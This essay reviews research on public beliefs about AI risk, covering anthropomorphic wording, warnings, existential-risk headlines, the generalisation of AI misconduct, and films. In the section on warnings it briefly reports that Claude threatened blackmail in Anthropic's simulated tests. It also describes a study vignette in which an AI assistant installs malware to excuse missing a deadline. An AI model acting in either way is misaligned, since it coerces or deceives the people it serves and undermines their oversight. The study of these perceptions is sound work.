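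For loss of control, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect was 7.14 when Hou and colleagues pooled the two technologies, 4.88 for recommendation systems alone and 1.94 for language models alone. They treat factors below 3 as inconclusive, which includes the result for language models. Someone who initially thought an effect and no effect equally likely should be about 88% confident in no effect after seeing the pooled result (7.14/8.14), but only about 66% confident after the result for language models.

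| Packet | Readers | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, anthropomorphic | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 | -0.29 |
| Language models, plain | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 | -0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 | -0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 | -0.69 |
| Warnings | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 | -0.14 |

The table shows average agreement on a five-point scale. For language models, agreement fell 0.12 points less among people who read the anthropomorphic version, as critics of such language would expect. For recommendation systems, it fell 0.06 points more. The pooled effect is the average of these two differences, only 0.03 points, so the pooled evidence for "no effect" comes partly from averaging two small differences in opposite directions.

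This matters because fears of AI escaping human control are mostly about systems like language models, not software that recommends films. The 0.12-point difference has a margin of error of about 0.15, judging by the paper's significance test. Describing language models in human terms could therefore have no effect on beliefs about loss of control, or could raise agreement by up to a quarter of a point, but a large immediate effect is unlikely.

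A Bayes factor also depends on the size of effect that researchers expect. Hou and colleagues expected most effects on this scale to be within about half a point. When they repeated the calculation for language models, the factor in favour of no effect was 1.09 with a narrower range and 2.84 with a wider one, so the result was still inconclusive.

Other tests of vocabulary have had similar results. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment by Inie and colleagues in which anthropomorphic descriptions did not affect trust in AI systems overall. In an older study of autonomous weapons, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that people supported a campaign to ban them about as much when it was called the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" as when it was described neutrally. She concluded that people fear the weapons themselves rather than the label.

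None of this rules out a gradual effect from anthropomorphic language. Even the people who read the plain packet had probably heard for years that AI "thinks" and "learns", and eight pages of careful prose could hardly undo that. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a small difference in exposure to such language.

### Reading warnings about AI

The fifth packet contained excerpts from three articles. The first was the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic AI risks, and the second was a 2023 *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google and warned of AI's dangers. The third described tests by Anthropic in which AI models misbehaved in simulated companies. In one test, Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair to his wife and superiors.

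After people read the warnings, their average rating of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The Bayes factors in favour of a real change were 147,324 for the first drop and about 37 for the second.

The result for loss of control was much less clear. Agreement fell by only 0.14 points, and the Bayes factor of 1.47 in favour of no change is inconclusive. It would be odd if reading about blackmail and catastrophe had made people less worried about losing control of AI, and the questions are a better explanation for the drop.

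Before reading, participants judged whether AI can influence people's opinions, whether people may rely on it too much, and whether it may become harder to override. Afterwards they judged whether AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, whether people may be unable to control the harm it does, and whether they may become unable to turn it off. Agreement fell in all five groups, probably because the second set of claims is harder to accept. Someone who readily agrees that AI influences opinions may doubt that it could ever prevent people from turning it off.

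The change in questions matters less for the comparison of anthropomorphic and plain language, because every group answered the same questions. But to measure the effect of the warnings, Hou and colleagues only compared people's answers before and after reading them. Because the questions changed in between, agreement could have fallen even if worry increased.

A rough comparison with the other packets, which the researchers did not publish, suggests that the warnings may have made people somewhat more likely to believe in a loss of control than a neutral article about language models would have. Agreement fell by an average of 0.35 points among people who read about language models, 0.21 points more than among those who read the warnings. Based on the paper's significance tests, the margin of error for that difference is about 0.18 points.

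That evidence is weak, partly because it comes from a comparison chosen after the results were known. The quiz also excluded 16% of the people assigned to read about language models but only 3% of those assigned the warnings, so the remaining groups may have differed in how carefully they read. The language-model articles were not neutral on this subject either, because they told readers that nobody fully understands these models and that understanding them is a step towards controlling future ones. One of the later statements made almost the same claim.

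The warnings group had only 97 people, so the experiment could easily miss a small effect. In a better test, everyone would answer the same questions, and one group would read about something other than AI. The researchers would also need to separate Anthropic's tests from the other warnings to find out whether evidence of AI misbehaviour is more persuasive than an expert's opinion.

The paper also does not settle whether explaining the technical limits of AI would reassure people. Readers of the articles explaining how language models work rated AI's social impact 0.13 points higher afterwards, whichever version they read. But one of those articles was an OpenAI press release comparing a model's performance with that of PhD students. To test the effect of explaining technical limits, researchers would need to tell people what AI agents still fail at, then ask them whether such agents could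 escape human control.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used much larger samples and a proper control group. Its three experiments, run between February and June 2024, included 10,800 people in total, most in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Each randomly assigned treatment group read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The control group read no headlines.

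The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.25 if one reader in four moved up one point and nobody else changed their answer.

This is better evidence than the fifth packet that warnings can affect belief in extreme risks, but it leaves some doubt about which belief changed. Respondents were asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so their answers could reflect what they thought AI could do or what they thought it would do. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this problem and asked about likelihood separately in the later experiments. For existential risks, though, the article's main text reports the effect on beliefs about capability but not on beliefs about likelihood.

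The studies were mainly meant to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the popular argument that it does into several claims. One is that such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper points out that the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the concern about extinction.

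Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that readers became less concerned about immediate harms. In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms too. In the second, readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment, where the estimate was 0.11 points higher. The correction is important because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and a 5% threshold would produce three or four positive results on average even if none were true.

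People in all the groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but expected both to have a similar impact if they occurred. Warnings can evidently add a new worry without displacing others.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in institutions. A reader can worry about both bias and extinction, but a government with one team of AI specialists may have to choose which to work on first.

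Neither set of experiments shows how long the effects last. Outside an experiment, people see warnings repeatedly, along with replies to them. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) provides some evidence over a longer period. In Switzerland, acceptance of AI fell and demand for human control rose between surveys in 2022 and 2023, a period of heavy news coverage of AI. The researchers suspect that reports of chatbots' errors and biases contributed, but they did not test this. People could also have become more cautious after using a chatbot. They can also want a person to check an AI's medical diagnosis without believing that AI could escape human control.

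### When one AI misbehaves

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested whether people hold one AI system's misconduct against other AI systems. They ran two experiments with Americans recruited on Prolific, about 720 in the first and 684 in the second.

Participants read a story about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software on company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it followed standard procedure and installed ordinary software. Participants were randomly assigned to one of these versions and to either a human or an AI assistant.

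People then rated, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), how likely the assistant, and assistants like it, were to do various bad things. One was to "do something illegal even if an authority figure told them not to", which comes close to acting against developers. The researchers averaged the answers into a single score.

In the first experiment, one chatbot's misconduct raised the score for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93. A human assistant's misconduct raised the score for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two increases was too small to rule out chance.

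The second experiment gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about all AIs and all humans.

| Score for bad behaviour, second experiment | After ordinary conduct | After misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| The AI assistant | 2.38 | 5.17 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| The human assistant | 2.70 | 5.58 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The score for AIs in general rose by 1.10 points, about 40% of the rise for the AI assistant. The score for humans in general barely changed. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as similar to one another but know from experience that humans vary, although they did not test this explanation. They also cite earlier experiments on government welfare programmes, in which Longoni and colleagues found that people generalised more from an AI's mistake than from a human's.

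The "double standard" is a difference in how much people generalise. Even after reading about the AI's misconduct, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave badly than humans.

These results make it plausible that a widely reported incident at one company could affect how people see other companies' systems. But the story explicitly described the AI as acting intentionally, which reports of real incidents seldom do, and it was about an office assistant avoiding work. The experiments included no question about loss of control, and someone could decide that AIs are dishonest but still be confident that people can switch them off. There was also no follow-up survey, so the effect could have faded within days.

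### Have films taught people to fear AI?

The best-known evidence about stories and public beliefs comes from *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), which was published before ChatGPT was released. It surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel, weighted to represent the UK population. Respondents read four hopes and four fears about AI and said whether they had heard of each in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it, and how likely they thought it was to come true.

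The fear that AI might enable computers to become "more powerful than us" was among the best-known ideas on the list, as the table shows. The last two columns count people who chose one of the three most extreme answers on a ten-point scale.

| Idea about AI | Had heard of it | Concerned | Think it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them | 55% | 51% | 35% |
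| Computers make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| AI strengthens the military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| People prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 18% |

Of the 622 people who answered when asked to describe AI to a friend, 156 (25%) mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues summarise this as a quarter thinking that AI "meant robots", which slightly overstates the result, because someone could mention a robot as an example. They worry that people who imagine AI as a physical machine will think of armed robots rather than biased algorithms.

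Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. The researchers considered 14 too few to support a conclusion. Fiction may still have influenced more people, because people may forget where they got an idea.

The survey shows that hearing an idea is different from believing it. Although 44% of respondents had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, only 30% rated this as likely, so at least 14% had heard the idea but did not rate it as likely. Similarly, 42% thought AI was likely to strengthen the military, but only 30% said they had come across that idea, so at least 12% found it likely without having heard it before. Familiarity did not match concern either. Respondents were as concerned about people preferring AI's company as about people relying on machines too much, although far fewer had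 heard of people preferring AI's company.

Even if everyone who knew the story had believed it, the story might not have caused the belief. Someone already worried about AI may pay more attention to films about it. An interest in technology could lead a person both to watch science fiction and to form opinions about AI. The question about familiarity also covered news and conversation, so the answers don't show whether people knew the story from *The Terminator* or from a newspaper interview with a worried scientist.

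People also use films to express worries they have for other reasons. The Minnesota truck driver who mentioned *Terminator*, for example, was mainly afraid of losing his job.

Surveys can compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) did this with national survey data. Such correlations have the same problem, and they don't always fit the idea that films cause fear. Some films, such as *Wall-E*, have lovable robots, and in the preliminary results of *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, people who had seen more films about robots felt more positive about robots.

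People who have avoided these stories are also hard to find. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Many of that 19% must have picked up the plots from jokes and adverts. They probably also differ from filmgoers in age and interests, which makes them a poor comparison group.

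An experiment would give better evidence. In an invented example, researchers randomly assign 400 people to watch a film in which an AI turns on its makers, and another 400 to watch an equally tense film without AI. A month later, 46% of the first group and 38% of the second say that AI could escape human control. The 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it would be some evidence that the film had an effect. The month's delay matters because a frightening film may affect people's answers for an evening without changing what they believe.

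Experiments on other subjects show that fiction can change attitudes. Across the three experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. By analogy, a film about rogue AI might increase support for strict laws without making people think an escape is more likely.

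Researchers could also keep the story the same and vary whether people think it is true. Stanislava Naneva did something similar in her thesis. Participants who believed that robots were real reported more positive attitudes to them than those who believed the same robots were fictional. Researchers could tell half the readers that an account of AI agents breaking into a company came from a news report, and the other half that it came from a novel. If both groups became equally convinced that AI could escape, the story itself would be persuading them, but if only the first group did, they would be responding to what they took as evidence.

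Even a well-designed experiment of this kind would measure only the effect of one more story, because most adults have already seen or heard of many. If another film made no difference, films might never have influenced people's beliefs about AI, or they might have done so years earlier.
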